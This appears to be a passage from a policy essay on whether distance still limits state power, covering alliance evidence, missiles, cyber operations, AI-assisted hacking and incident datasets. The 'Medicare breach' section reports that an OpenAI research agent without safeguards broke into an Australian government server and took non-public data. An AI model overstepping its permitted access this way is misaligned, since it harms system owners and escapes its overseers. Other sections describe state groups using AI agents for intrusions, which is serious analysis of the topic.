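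Buhaug and Gleditsch denied that territorial disputes were the whole explanation, and Reed and Chiba's results also suggest that something else is involved. Reed and Chiba tested whether neighbours fight more because of measurable differences, such as how evenly matched they are, how much they trade and whether they are democracies. These differences explained some of the gap, but most of it arose because neighbours behaved differently from distant states in the same circumstances. Alliances, for instance, were associated with fewer disputes between neighbours but more between distant states. This difference in behaviour fits the idea that neighbours are especially sensitive about territory, but it could also reflect how easily they can attack each other.

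### Alliances within missile range

States' alliances show whom they want help against. The main evidence in Walt's *The Origins of Alliances* comes from 36 alliances in the Middle East between 1955 and 1979. For most of this period, both superpowers had missiles that could reach the region, but its governments formed alliances mainly in response to threats from one another and were much less concerned with the global balance of power.

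When Iraq joined a Western-backed defence pact in 1955, Egypt signed its own pacts with Syria and Saudi Arabia. Kuwait called in British troops in 1961 after its neighbour Iraq claimed the whole country. In 1962 Egypt sent an army to Yemen, on Saudi Arabia's southern border, and the Saudi king joined forces with the king of Jordan, although their families were old rivals. All these governments worried most about countries in their own region, even though they were vulnerable to Soviet and American missiles.

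The two superpowers, by contrast, each treated the other as its main opponent despite the distance between them, and chose their Middle Eastern allies accordingly. A rival's power mattered more to them than its location.

Walt's cases also include an early example of a state exerting power across borders without an army. Egypt's radio station Voice of the Arabs urged listeners in other Arab countries to turn against their kings, and the kings saw the broadcasts as a serious threat. Geography did little to block the signal, but the broadcasts' influence depended on listeners who shared Egypt's language and admired its president, Gamal Abdel Nasser.

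Cold War Europe comes closer to comparing states with similar weapons at different distances. By the late 1960s, both superpowers could destroy any city in Western Europe within about half an hour. Most West European governments still saw the Soviet Union as the threat and wanted American troops to stay. Even France, which left NATO's military command in 1966, remained in the alliance.

The comparison is imperfect because Europeans also trusted American intentions more. But missiles had made the two countries alike in only one kind of power. The Soviet Union also had a large army in East Germany, and the United States had no similar force with which to threaten Western Europe.

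Location could matter even for missiles. By 1962 the Soviet Union had a small number that could hit the United States from Soviet territory. That year it secretly began placing shorter-range missiles in Cuba. The American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, said privately that he thought this did not change the strategic balance at all, but his military chiefs thought it changed the balance substantially. President Kennedy imposed a naval blockade and demanded that the missiles leave.

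The American reaction can't be attributed to fear of nearness alone, because the missiles in Cuba would have greatly increased the number of Soviet warheads able to reach American cities, and the secrecy made Soviet intentions look worse. Still, McNamara's remark shows that an official could think a deployment close to home added nothing to the danger while his government treated it as intolerable.

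### Why missiles changed less than forecast

A missile can destroy a city, but a government that wants to hold territory still has to send soldiers. McCallion (2024), in *Grand strategy*, points out that a conqueror gains little from land it has turned into a wasteland, so long-range missiles are useful mainly for deterring, coercing or punishing an enemy. McCallion also notes, based on the record of air campaigns since the Second World War, that bombing alone is an unreliable way to make an enemy surrender.

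Deterrence discourages states from using their most destructive missiles, because a government that launches a nuclear attack on another nuclear power, or on one of its allies, risks destruction in return. A distant state therefore can't easily use nuclear threats to win an ordinary dispute. Herz understood this but didn't find it very reassuring, because leaders might start a suicidal war anyway.

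Like missiles, digital attacks can't occupy land. But states can use them much more freely, because stealing files or shutting down a hospital's computers is unlikely to start a nuclear war. The history of missiles therefore helps us judge whether digital power will make distant conquest easier, but it's a poor guide to how often distant states will do lesser kinds of harm.

In *The Territorial State Revisited*, Herz (1968) withdrew some of his earlier claims and saw signs of a "new territoriality". One sign, according to Stirk, was that intercontinental missiles had made overseas bases less important. In the 1950s, Herz had seen bases on allies' territory as one sign that the old system of separate states was breaking down, so a longer-range weapon could make it easier for states to keep to their own territory. He remained pessimistic about whether the new territoriality would last.

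Long-range weapons can also make it harder to send an army abroad. McCallion borrows the strategist Patrick Porter's distinction between physical distance and strategic distance, which depends on what an army has to fight through on the way. Taiwan is about 100 miles from mainland China and 5,000 miles from Hawaii. Chinese missiles can now reach as far as the American island of Guam, so American ships and aircraft would come under fire long before they reached Taiwan. The strategic distance from Hawaii to Taiwan has therefore grown since 1950.

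The military analyst Kieran Webb defended Boulding's gradient on similar grounds in 2007. He was responding to Boulding's own later doubts and to President George W. Bush, who had announced plans in 2004 to bring many American troops home from overseas bases. Webb argued that distance still matters because war is competitive, so a country can't count on an advantage in transport or weapons lasting once its enemies respond. He added that great powers decline, and a state that can afford to move forces around the world today may not be able to later.

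Aircraft could cross the world in a day by the Gulf War of 1990–91, but even the richest country still had to send most of its army's equipment by slower ships. According to Webb, ships delivered 94.4 per cent of the cargo and aircraft 5.6 per cent. Much of the sea cargo was fuel moved within the region, but with fuel excluded, ships still carried about 85 per cent.

Webb and Wohlstetter disagree less than they seem to. Wohlstetter showed that a rich country with safe sea routes can supply a distant war at little extra cost. Webb argues that the wealth and the safe routes may not last. A country that loses either will again find distant wars expensive to supply.

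### Why so few states balanced against the United States after 1991

After the Soviet collapse, the United States was by far the strongest state, and by 2005 it accounted for nearly half of the world's military spending. No alliance of great powers formed against it. France, Germany and Russia opposed the invasion of Iraq in 2003, and Turkey refused to let American troops attack from its territory. Some political scientists called this "soft balancing", but none of these countries promised to fight the United States or built up its forces to match American power.

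One explanation is that the United States was too far away to conquer any strong state. In *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), the political scientist John Mearsheimer called this the "stopping power of water". An army crossing an ocean needs control of the sea and the air, and must then land its soldiers and supplies under fire. McCallion argues that this both protects the United States and limits the threat it can pose to strong states in Europe and Asia. His employer, Defense Priorities, favours a smaller American military role abroad. Wohlstetter wanted the opposite policy and stressed that distance added little cost.

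Jack Levy and William Thompson, in *Balancing on Land and at Sea* (2010), tested a related idea on five centuries of alliances and found that European powers often formed coalitions against a dominant land power, but much less often against the leading sea power. Coalitions against the leading sea power were fewer and smaller when naval power was more concentrated, and states were more likely to ally with the leader than against it. Levy and Thompson argue that this is because sea powers mostly want access to markets and are less interested in taking territory from other great powers. Exceptions include the war of 1778–83, when France, Spain and the Netherlands all fought Britain.

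Distance alone is an inadequate explanation because the United States also stationed forces overseas. In the mid-1990s it kept about 100,000 troops in Europe and about as many in East Asia. Bases reduce the effect of distance, as in Boulding's model, yet the host governments mostly wanted the troops to stay. Mearsheimer could reply that these forces were too small to conquer Germany or Japan. But the hosts must also have believed that Washington had no wish to try, and that belief may explain as much as the ocean does.

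Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth gave a rival explanation in *World Out of Balance* (2008). They argued that states can form a coalition to stop a country from becoming dominant, but that once its lead is large enough, opposing it becomes too difficult. Each possible member would prefer the others to take the risk. On this view, states did not unite against the United States because no realistic coalition could have matched it.

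Geography is also part of this explanation. The possible challengers, such as China and Russia, have strong neighbours. If one of them built up its forces to oppose the United States, its neighbours would feel threatened first and might turn to Washington for help.

These explanations lead to different expectations if distance loses its effect. If water was the main protection, states that had felt safe from the United States would have more reason to balance against it. But digital power doesn't carry armies across the sea, so Mearsheimer's argument about conquest would still hold. Alliances would change only if governments came to fear digital harm nearly as much as invasion. If Levy and Thompson are right, a distant AI leader could resemble a sea power, with customers almost everywhere and little interest in their land. Other states would then have little reason to unite against it unless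 it used its position to coerce them.

If Brooks and Wohlforth are right, longer reach makes little difference while the leader's advantage is overwhelming, because a coalition would still be too weak to balance the leader. Balancing should become more likely as the lead shrinks, even if oceans protect countries as well as before. If distance stopped mattering, the leader would also lose an advantage, because a challenger's neighbours would no longer have more reason than other countries to fear it.

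American reach in AI may be growing while China is only months behind, so either explanation could fit governments' reactions to American AI. The distance explanation makes the more specific prediction that new opposition should come mostly from countries overseas, because Canada and Mexico have always been within easy reach of American power.

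## Which parts of a cyber operation still depend on distance?

Sending the code for a cyber operation takes little time, even across an ocean. A state's operators spend far more time learning how a target works and getting into it, and some of these tasks are harder when the target is far away.

### Six stages of an operation

Operators choose a target, learn about it, gain entry and stay unnoticed. They then cause an effect, such as a theft or a shutdown, and someone takes advantage of it, perhaps by reading the stolen files or sending in aircraft while the enemy's radar is down.

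*The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by Booz Allen Hamilton, a consultancy that sells cyber services, divides an attack into seven technical stages, from scanning the target's systems to controlling its network. These stages don't include the decision to attack or what the attacker does after taking control, and distance matters a good deal for both.

| Stage | What can make a distant target harder | Does AI lower that cost? |
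|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target | Less knowledge of what matters in the country | A little |
| Learning about it | Foreign language, unfamiliar equipment and habits | A lot for anything written down |
| Gaining entry | Nothing, if the system is online; a journey or a recruit, if it isn't | A lot online, hardly at all offline |
| Staying unnoticed | Foreign connections and foreign habits stand out | Partly, but current AI tools are easy to detect |
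| Causing an effect | Specialised machinery that operators can't examine | Partly |
| Exploiting the effect | The need for soldiers, aircraft or accomplices on the spot | Very little |

### Knowing a distant target

Governments pick targets according to what they want, and they usually want more from countries they have dealings with. According to *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, AI probably won't fundamentally change the goals of hostile actors, but will help them work faster and on a larger scale. Cheaper operations could still widen the choice of targets. An intelligence service that can afford to watch only twenty foreign ministries will leave out remote countries of little interest, but might include them if it could watch a hundred.

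Language and local knowledge matter most when attackers are learning about their target. In February 2016, hackers whom American prosecutors later linked to North Korea broke into Bangladesh's central bank and ordered transfers of nearly a billion dollars. They knew enough about local habits to act as the Bangladeshi weekend began, just before a public holiday in Manila, where most of the money was going. But in one order they misspelled "foundation" as "fandation", a mistake a language model would have caught, and a bank handling the payment queried it.

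The thieves still got 81 million dollars, but they needed people in the Philippines to do it. Accomplices had opened bank accounts in Manila months earlier, and others moved the money through casinos. Even if AI had improved the hackers' spelling, someone would still have had to carry the cash out of a casino.

### When operators have to travel

Breaking into a system on the internet takes about as much work from 10,000 km away as from next door, but many of the systems that governments guard most closely aren't on the internet. Stuxnet, the code that wrecked centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant around 2010, had to get into a building whose control computers had no outside connection. The Dutch newspaper *de Volkskrant* reported that Dutch intelligence had recruited an engineer to help bring it in. The attackers, whom journalists have identified as the United States and Israel, had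 also tested the code on centrifuges like Iran's.

Russian military intelligence has sent hackers abroad when working from Moscow wasn't enough. A 2018 American indictment describes officers flying to Rio de Janeiro and Lausanne in 2016 to access anti-doping officials' accounts through the wireless networks the officials used there. In April 2018 Dutch counter-intelligence caught four Russians in The Hague with a hire car parked beside the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, its boot full of equipment for intercepting wireless traffic. The Dutch expelled them and later published their passports. Hackers who travel can expose their colleagues and risk arrest on foreign charges they could ignore at home.

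The same service later found a way to get close to a target without travelling. The security company Volexity described an intrusion into an organisation in Washington in early 2022, shortly before the invasion of Ukraine. The hackers had a working password for the organisation's wireless network but were too far away to connect. So they remotely broke into another organisation across the street and connected from its equipment, which was within range.

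Staying unnoticed can also require a local helper. North Koreans who take remote jobs at American companies under false names need an American address where the employer can send a laptop. Christina Chapman kept dozens of these laptops running in her Arizona home so that the workers appeared to be in the United States. Her scheme involved 309 companies, and in 2025 a court sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison. Most hackers can instead rent a server in the target's country or take over somebody else's computer there.

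### What AI has changed

The NCSC said on 24 November 2026 that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that attackers used "agentic offensive frameworks", software that lets an AI model carry out an intrusion step by step. Developers had built these frameworks to test organisations' defences. Attackers paired them with cheap open-weight models or with illegally resold access to other models.

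The agency thought that the frameworks worked faster than people, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run. But they exploited no new kinds of weakness, and ordinary security practice could have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, had made a similar point in a speech three weeks earlier. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) previewed the speech, in which he attributed the danger to old flaws that attackers could now find and exploit on a huge scale.

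In December the FBI warned in *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) of AI-assisted campaigns worldwide since at least October. Attackers were using AI at several stages, from studying the target to stealing its data. The FBI did not identify the attackers (Skinner, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, 2026). That same week, the US cybersecurity agency CISA said it had responded to "numerous" incidents of this kind. People still choose the targets and supervise the attacks, according to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026).

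The FBI's main example is ARTEX, an open-source framework that appeared in July 2026. The code-sharing site GitHub removed it on 8 October. ThreatRoundup cites a count of 8,427 ARTEX control pages visible on the internet between June and late November, 7,596 of which first appeared after the removal. Some belong to researchers and professional testers rather than attackers, but the count still shows that the removal did little to stop the tool from spreading.

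These warnings are biased because agencies can report only what somebody has noticed. The NCSC describes the current frameworks as noisy, meaning they leave obvious traces. A careful intelligence service would avoid that, so the reported rise may reflect the activity of criminals and careless attackers more than that of the most capable states.

States do use AI in cyber operations. In November 2025, the AI company Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its model, Claude, to do most of the work of an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations, with people stepping in at a few important decisions. Booz Allen Hamilton reports that suspected Chinese state hackers had used autonomous tools against several government bodies in an Asian country by mid-August 2026. The Australian Signals Directorate also says that state-backed hackers use AI to find weaknesses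 faster (The Straits Times, *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat*, 2026).

An AI leader's advantage in these tools doesn't last long. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by the research group Epoch AI in October 2026, Barry found that the best open-weight model scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. The UK's AI Security Institute had tested slightly older models and reported a gap of four to seven months in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The two groups used different tests, so their figures don't show that the gap widened between the studies.

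Open-weight models are also cheap to use. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) examines the delay between the publication of a security fix and its delivery to users. It reports that an open-weight model could turn published fixes for a popular browser into working attacks before users had the update, for about $1,000 each time.

If almost any government can download a capable hacking model, both a country's neighbours and the distant AI leader become more dangerous to it. In Walt's terms, this looks more like a rise in offensive capability (O) than a change in the role of distance (d).

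The effect of distance depends on which tasks AI speeds up. Suppose, for illustration, that an intrusion takes 100 hours of technical work wherever the target is. Learning the target's language, institutions and habits takes another 5 hours for a neighbour and 50 for a distant country.

| | Neighbour | Distant country | Distant ÷ near |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 105 hours | 150 hours | 1.4 |
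| AI cuts technical work by 80% | 25 hours | 70 hours | 2.8 |
| AI cuts both kinds of work by 80% | 21 hours | 30 hours | 1.4 |

When AI speeds up only the technical work, the distant target becomes easier to attack but takes twice as much effort relative to the neighbour. Distance matters less in relative terms only if AI saves a larger share of the local research than of the technical work. This is plausible for a ministry's email, because language models are good at translation and at reading foreign documents, but less plausible for a power station with old, undocumented equipment that only its engineers understand.

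Defenders can use AI too. Lohn's *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) collects nine arguments that cyber conflict favours attackers, nine that it favours defenders, and 48 claims about its character. He concluded that AI would strengthen some of these advantages and weaken others, and that there was no single overall answer. David Chismon, a technology chief at the NCSC, expects attackers to gain more in the short term because autonomous defences aren't yet reliable enough.

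### The Medicare breach

On 19 June 2026, an AI agent belonging to OpenAI broke into an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco is about 12,000 km from Canberra. Neither a government nor anyone at OpenAI had ordered an attack.

OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents that the Australian government gave to parliament to reconstruct what happened next. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency. It then found a way to make the Medicare site's server carry out its instructions, and retrieved both public and non-public material. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent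 had reached patients' records or personal information, or deleted anything.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of past agent runs. It emailed the Australian agency responsible on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, using an inbox meant for tips from the public. Staff there saw the message almost 36 hours later, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

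Distance did not protect Australia in this case. The agent reached the server because its task led there, and a similar task could have led it to any country with a public website. The loss-of-interest gradient did not protect Australia either, because the agent needed no quarrel with it. The case also doesn't fit Walt's idea of perceived intentions, because no foreign government intended anything.

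The Medicare breach did little damage, and a friendly company reported it and offered to help. It is therefore good evidence that accidents can cause harm from far away, but weak evidence of how much harm a distant government could do on purpose. Australia still considered the breach serious enough to plan a dedicated regulator and large penalties, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

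### Can cyber attacks replace force?

Gartzke argued in *The Myth of Cyberwar* (2013) that even successful cyber attacks can rarely achieve on their own what states go to war for. They don't take or hold territory, and most of the damage is temporary because the victim can repair its systems. An attacker needs armed force to make a brief advantage last.

His main comparison is Pearl Harbor. Japan bombed the American fleet in 1941 so that it could seize South-East Asia while the United States was unable to interfere. The raid would have made little sense without an army ready to use the time it gained. Similarly, a country that blacked out American cities and then did nothing would soon face an angry United States with its power restored.

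Cyber attacks are also hard to use as threats. A general can parade tanks through the capital without making them less useful in war, but a government that reveals how it would break into an enemy's power grid gives the enemy a chance to fix the flaw. If it reveals nothing, the enemy may not believe the threat. Gartzke concluded that cyber attacks mainly help states that are already strong, because those states have the forces to follow them up.

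Lucas Kello disagreed in *The Meaning of the Cyber Revolution*, published in the same issue of *International Security*. He thought scholars focused too narrowly on whether a cyber attack counts as war. Code can do serious economic and social harm without killing anyone or moving a border, which widens the range of hostile acts between war and peace. He also thought defence was unusually difficult and that private groups could start crises governments would struggle to control.

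Both could be right, since Gartzke writes mostly about conquest and coercion and Kello about harm. The capacity claim depends mainly on how much harm cyber attacks do when no army follows, and recent wars provide some evidence of this.

About an hour before Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, Russian hackers disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems in an attack aimed at Ukrainian military communications. Russia was attempting what Gartzke described, a cyberattack with soldiers ready to use the confusion, but its advance on Kyiv failed. The attack also cut remote monitoring for about 5,800 wind turbines in Germany, which was hundreds of kilometres from the fighting and wasn't the target.

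Russia has attacked Ukraine's electricity supply with both code and explosives, so the two can be compared more directly. In December 2015, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers for up to six hours. In the autumn of 2022, Russia fired missiles and drones at the grid, and by mid-November Ukraine's prime minister said that nearly half of the energy system was out of action. A company can restart a computer in hours, but a destroyed transformer can take months to replace. Lohn, too, cites the limited role of cyber attacks in the invasion as some evidence that they are less useful to attackers than people had believed.

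Kello's best example from Ukraine is the attack on Kyivstar, the country's largest mobile operator. In December 2023, hackers wiped much of its network and left about 24 million customers without service, some of them for days. Air-raid sirens failed in some places. Ukraine's security service said that the hackers had been inside the network since at least May, so the attack had taken more than half a year to prepare.

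Ukraine may be a poor test of what a distant state would do, because Russia is next door and can use missiles, so it has less reason to rely on hackers. The 2026 war with Iran is a more useful test because the distances between attackers and victims varied widely.

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. General Dan Caine, the most senior American officer, said afterwards that the military's cyber and space commands had acted first, to disrupt Iran's communications and sensors. The *Financial Times* reported that Israel had access to Tehran's traffic cameras for years and used them to learn the routines of the guards around Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The cameras helped Israel find Khamenei, but it still needed aircraft to carry out the strike that killed him on the first day.

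Years of patient access also fit an argument by Stefan Soesanto and Wiktoria Gajos in *New Thinking on UK Cyber Effects*, a collection from the defence think tank RUSI (MacColl, De Angelis and colleagues, 2026). They treat wartime cyber operations as a form of manoeuvre in their own right. They argue that success comes from building up access and disruption over time, and that such campaigns can wear down an enemy's ability to fight, recover and govern. Gartzke would probably accept the first point but ask for an example of cyber operations wearing down an enemy in this way without bombing.

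Iran's retaliation varied with distance. It fired missiles and drones at Israel and at countries across the Gulf, causing explosions and deaths, but had no practical way to bomb the American mainland. In March, Handala, a hacking group linked to Iran, claimed an attack that disrupted manufacturing and shipping at Stryker, a medical equipment company based in Michigan. Iran's side could therefore still do some harm 10,000 km away, as Kello would expect.

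The attack on Stryker used digital power alone, which slightly narrows the gap between near and distant targets. The operations against Iran's communications and cameras made air power more effective, and that kind of digital power is worth most where aircraft and missiles can already reach. The more damaging wartime uses have also worked by strengthening air power, so they are weak evidence that distance no longer limits the capacity to harm.

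### Does a tenth of a second matter?

Distance also causes a delay, called latency, that no technology can remove. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km a second, so a signal and its reply take about 100 milliseconds in total when the target is 10,000 km away, and 5 milliseconds when it is 500 km away. Real cables make the delay somewhat longer because they don't run in straight lines.

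An intruder has to wait for the answer to one step before choosing the next. If an intrusion needs *n* exchanges in sequence, and the attacker takes *c* seconds to decide on each step, then at a distance of *d* kilometres

total time = n × (c + 2d ÷ 200,000).

With 1,000 exchanges, the formula gives these times:

| Time to decide each step | Target 500 km away | Target 10,000 km away |
|---|---|---|
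| 60 seconds (a person) | 16 h 40 min 5 s | 16 h 41 min 40 s |
| 2 seconds (an AI model) | 33 min 25 s | 35 min |
| 0.01 seconds (very fast software) | 15 s | 1 min 50 s |

The extra delay from distance is trivial for a human hacker, and it adds about 5 per cent to the time for an AI model that takes two seconds to decide. It becomes important only when decisions take about as long as the signal takes to travel, and a distant attacker then needs more than seven times as long as a nearby one.

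The delay that distance adds could matter if defences become automatic. Constantin (2026) reports in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* that the FBI wants organisations to contain AI attacks automatically. Suppose a defence system detects an intruder who still needs 20 exchanges to finish, and isolates the affected machine one second later. If each decision takes 0.01 seconds, an attacker 500 km away finishes in 0.3 seconds and succeeds, while one 10,000 km away needs 2.2 seconds and fails. Financial traders already pay to place their computers beside stock exchanges for much smaller advantages.

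Hackers can reduce delays by renting a server near the target. From a server 100 km away, the 20 exchanges take 0.22 seconds, however far the hackers are from that server. They can also leave software inside the target's network that acts without instructions from abroad. According to the FBI's warning, attackers may use cloud servers whose addresses change hands, which makes these servers hard to block permanently.

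An AI leader's best model may be a closely guarded secret, and running it on a rented computer abroad would risk theft. Unlike a human hacking team, the leader would therefore have to choose between running that model at home, with a longer delay, and running an open-weight model close to the target. Epoch AI's estimate implies that the open-weight model's hacking skills would be six or seven months out of date. While models still take seconds to decide each step, running the best one at home barely slows the operation.

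## Do states mostly hack their neighbours?

In most known cyber operations between rival states, both states were in the same region. This may be because hacking is harder from far away. But a state's enemies also tend to be nearby, so the same pattern could appear even if distance made hacking no harder.

### The first count of incidents

Valeriano and Maness (2014), in *The dynamics of cyber conflict between rival antagonists, 2001–11*, found 110 cyber incidents between states over eleven years. They looked only at rivals, meaning pairs of states with a long record of military confrontation, such as India and Pakistan. They found hacking in 20 of the 126 rivalries active in this period.

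The incidents fall into 45 disputes, most of them regional. *State-on-state Cyberconflicts* (Ross, 2017) quotes the definitions used for this grouping. An incident is a single operation against a state, while a dispute is a campaign between two states that can include several incidents and the responses to them. China started the most incidents, and Pakistan was the most frequent target.

*Roundtable, Volume XI, No. 7* (Choucri, Burton and colleagues, 2016) contains three reviews of the book that grew out of this research, along with Valeriano and Maness's reply. Valeriano and Maness searched Google News, reports, books and testimony for incidents. They counted an incident only if at least two sources, such as a government statement and a security company's report, blamed a state for it. They recorded the method, the type of target, the severity and the attacker's aim. One incident could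 involve thousands of attempts over several weeks, which partly explains why their total is so much smaller than the figures companies quote.

"Regional" here means that both states are in the same part of the world, whether or not they share a border. Iran and Israel qualify, for instance, although other countries lie between them. The result is therefore hard to compare with the finding that neighbours start most military disputes, which comes from Reed and Chiba, who count states within 400 miles of each other as neighbours. Russia and the United States meet that test because a Russian and an American island in the Bering Strait are only about 4 km apart. A Russian intrusion in Washington would then count as one between neighbours, though few people would call it local.

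### Most rivals live close together anyway

In the book, about three-quarters of the rivals that hacked each other were in the same region, and nearly all of these had a territorial dispute. One reviewer, the political scientist Paul Diehl, pointed out that most rivalries are regional to begin with, and that states rarely dispute territory far from home. He concluded that regionalism was better seen as "a fact of rivalry" than as a feature of cyber conflict. Ross made the same objection more bluntly, calling the regional hypothesis self-fulfilling.

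Whether they are right depends on a number that is easy to overlook, the share of all 126 rivalries that are regional. If 15 of the 20 pairs with hacking were regional and 5 were distant, the same finding could mean three different things:

| Share of all rivalries that are regional | Regional rivals with hacking | Distant rivals with hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 15 of 63 (24%) | 5 of 63 (8%) |
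| Three-quarters | 15 of 95 (16%) | 5 of 31 (16%) |
| Nine-tenths | 15 of 113 (13%) | 5 of 13 (38%) |

We can learn little about the effect of distance from the fact that most cyber disputes are regional unless we also know how many regional rivals did not hack each other. If three-quarters of cyber disputes are regional but only half of all rivalries are, nearby rivals are three times as likely as distant ones to hack each other. If three-quarters of rivalries are regional, distance makes no difference, and if nine-tenths are, distant rivals are more likely to hack each other.

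### China, Russia and the United States

Valeriano, Maness and others have since extended the data and named it the Dyadic Cyber Incident Dataset. Version 1.5, an intermediate release, can be compared with a separate database of physical hostility that includes protests and shows of force as well as fighting. The table counts each target once, however often the state attacked it between 2000 and the mid-2010s.

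| State | Rivals it hacked | Rivals it confronted physically |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 11 | 11 |
| China | 6 | 4 |
| United States | 4 | 11 |
| Iran | 4 | 5 |
| North Korea | 3 | 3 |
| Israel | 3 | 3 |
| All rivals | 42 | 110 |

China, Russia and the United States account for half of the 42 links in which one state hacked another. China's targets were mainly in its own region, and Russia hacked several of its neighbours while also confronting them physically. Including China and Russia therefore doesn't erase the regional pattern, although both can reach much farther.

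Another reviewer, Jon Lindsay, noticed that the United States is the exception. It hacked four rivals and five rivals hacked it, which accounts for nine of the 42 links. Its rivals are nearly all overseas, so the best-known regional finding fits the United States, the current AI leader, worst.

Counting links also gives a country that hacked a rival once the same weight as one that did it every month. Reports on individual campaigns give more weight to persistence. *A Decade-long Landscape of Advanced Persistent Threats* (Yuldoshkhujaev, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,509 of these reports from 2014 to 2023, mostly by security companies. "Advanced persistent threat" is the industry's term for a skilled group that tries to stay hidden in a network for a long time, usually on behalf of a state. The reports covered victims in 154 countries, and the United States was the most frequent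 target in all but three years. Since its only land neighbours are Canada and Mexico, most of the states suspected of hacking it must be far away.

In the other three years, the most frequent victim was a country with a hostile neighbour. It was South Korea in 2018 and 2023, and Ukraine in 2022, the year Russia invaded. The most active group over the decade was Lazarus, which governments link to North Korea, with 76 campaigns. Two groups tied to Russian intelligence followed, with 64 and 35. North Korea and Russia both have bitter enemies on their borders and regularly hack the United States, so they don't seem to have had to choose between nearby and distant targets.

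Version 2.0 of the dyadic data contains 433 incidents from 2000 to 2020, up from 266 in version 1.5, according to the Modern War Institute's *Tracking Competition in Cyberspace*. China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and the United States are the most active states. Espionage makes up 61 per cent of the incidents, simple disruption 28 per cent and more serious damage to systems about 11 per cent. No incident scored above six on a severity scale of one to ten. The dataset still includes only rivals, so Diehl's objection applies to this version too.

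### How governments react to being hacked

If nearby states are more frightening, a government might respond more angrily when a neighbour hacks it than when a distant state does. Maness and Valeriano tested this using a weekly score of how friendly or hostile each pair of rivals was from 2001 to 2011, based on everything from minor diplomatic exchanges to invasions. They checked whether the score changed after a cyber incident.

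Maness and Valeriano found that hacking mostly did not worsen relations between the countries involved. Relations did worsen after attacks that flood a website with traffic until it stops working, and after operations meant to force the victim to change its policy. The flooding attacks do little lasting damage, yet intrusions that could do more harm had no significant effect. When the study compared particular pairs of countries, regional rivals tended to react negatively to hacking, while more distant rivals hardly reacted.

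This is some of the most direct evidence that distance still shapes how governments respond to digital attacks, but it isn't very strong, because there are few pairs of states and some don't fit the pattern. Relations between China and Japan improved after Chinese operations, although the two are close together and dispute islands in the East China Sea. Pairs that included the United States, other than the one with China, tended to become more hostile, even though most were far apart. Most of the regional rivals also had territorial disputes, so they may have been reacting to those disputes rather than to distance.

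Iran's 2022 cyberattacks on Albania also go against the pattern, since Tirana is about 2,800 km from Tehran. Iran launched the destructive attacks on government systems because Albania was hosting the MEK, an exiled Iranian opposition group. Albania expelled Iran's diplomats and considered invoking Article 5 of the NATO treaty, which treats an attack on one member as an attack on all.

Hacking very rarely led to military confrontation at any distance. *Cyber Spillover* (Valeriano and Maness, 2014) links only three of the 110 incidents to a threat, display or use of force. These three involved Russia and Georgia during their war in 2008, China and Japan in the East China Sea, and Syria and the United States in 2011, when Syrian hackers defaced the State Department's website after the American ambassador visited a besieged city. Only the Georgian incident came before the military dispute, and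 Russia would have sent in its army anyway. Two of the three pairs were regional, but three cases are too few to support a conclusion about distance.

### Which attacks are missing?

All these figures leave out a great deal, and the gaps don't all distort the pattern in the same direction.

Restricting the data to rivals leaves out most possible attackers and victims. North Korea's robbery of Bangladesh's central bank wouldn't count, since the two countries aren't rivals. Spying between friendly states wouldn't count either, a gap that Valeriano and Maness acknowledged after Edward Snowden leaked documents about American surveillance in 2013. Both omissions probably make hacking look more regional than it is, because a state can steal money or secrets from a distant country with which it has no history of military confrontation.

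News coverage has the opposite effect, making the regional share of attacks look too small. Diehl noted that a search of mostly Western sources will find more Chinese attacks on the United States than attacks between minor powers on other continents. Many of the missing attacks between minor powers would be regional. In *The University of Maryland's Cyber Events Database 2.0*, Harry, Entrikin and Lucyshyn report that the United States made up 48.8 per cent of their recorded events for 2014–2024, but 36.9 per cent from 2025, after they added news in more than 65 languages. They attribute the fall mainly to better coverage. Most of their events are crimes, though, so the correction for attacks by states might be larger or smaller.

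Measuring an incident's distance also requires identifying the attacker. Among the reports that Yuldoshkhujaev and colleagues collected, 28 per cent didn't identify a group responsible and 41 per cent didn't identify a victim country. Fifteen sources supplied about half the reports. Some are based outside the United States, such as Kaspersky in Russia and Trend Micro in Japan, but a security company mostly sees what happens on its own customers' computers. The government of a country with few such customers, and no agency that publishes accusations, can be hacked for years without appearing in the data.

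The number of reports also fell from 207 for 2020 to 74 for 2023. Yuldoshkhujaev and colleagues treat the decline in recorded cases as a decline in activity, which is hard to believe of a period that included Russia's invasion of Ukraine. It seems more likely that companies published fewer reports or that the study's collections of reports were incomplete.

The dyadic dataset also has an American slant. US Army Cyber Command and other government staff contributed to version 2.0, and the researchers say they can moderate the resulting bias with open sources and consistent rules but can't remove it. Version 2.0 contains more American operations than earlier collections, but the United States has no reason to publicise its successes, and American companies have little reason to do so either.

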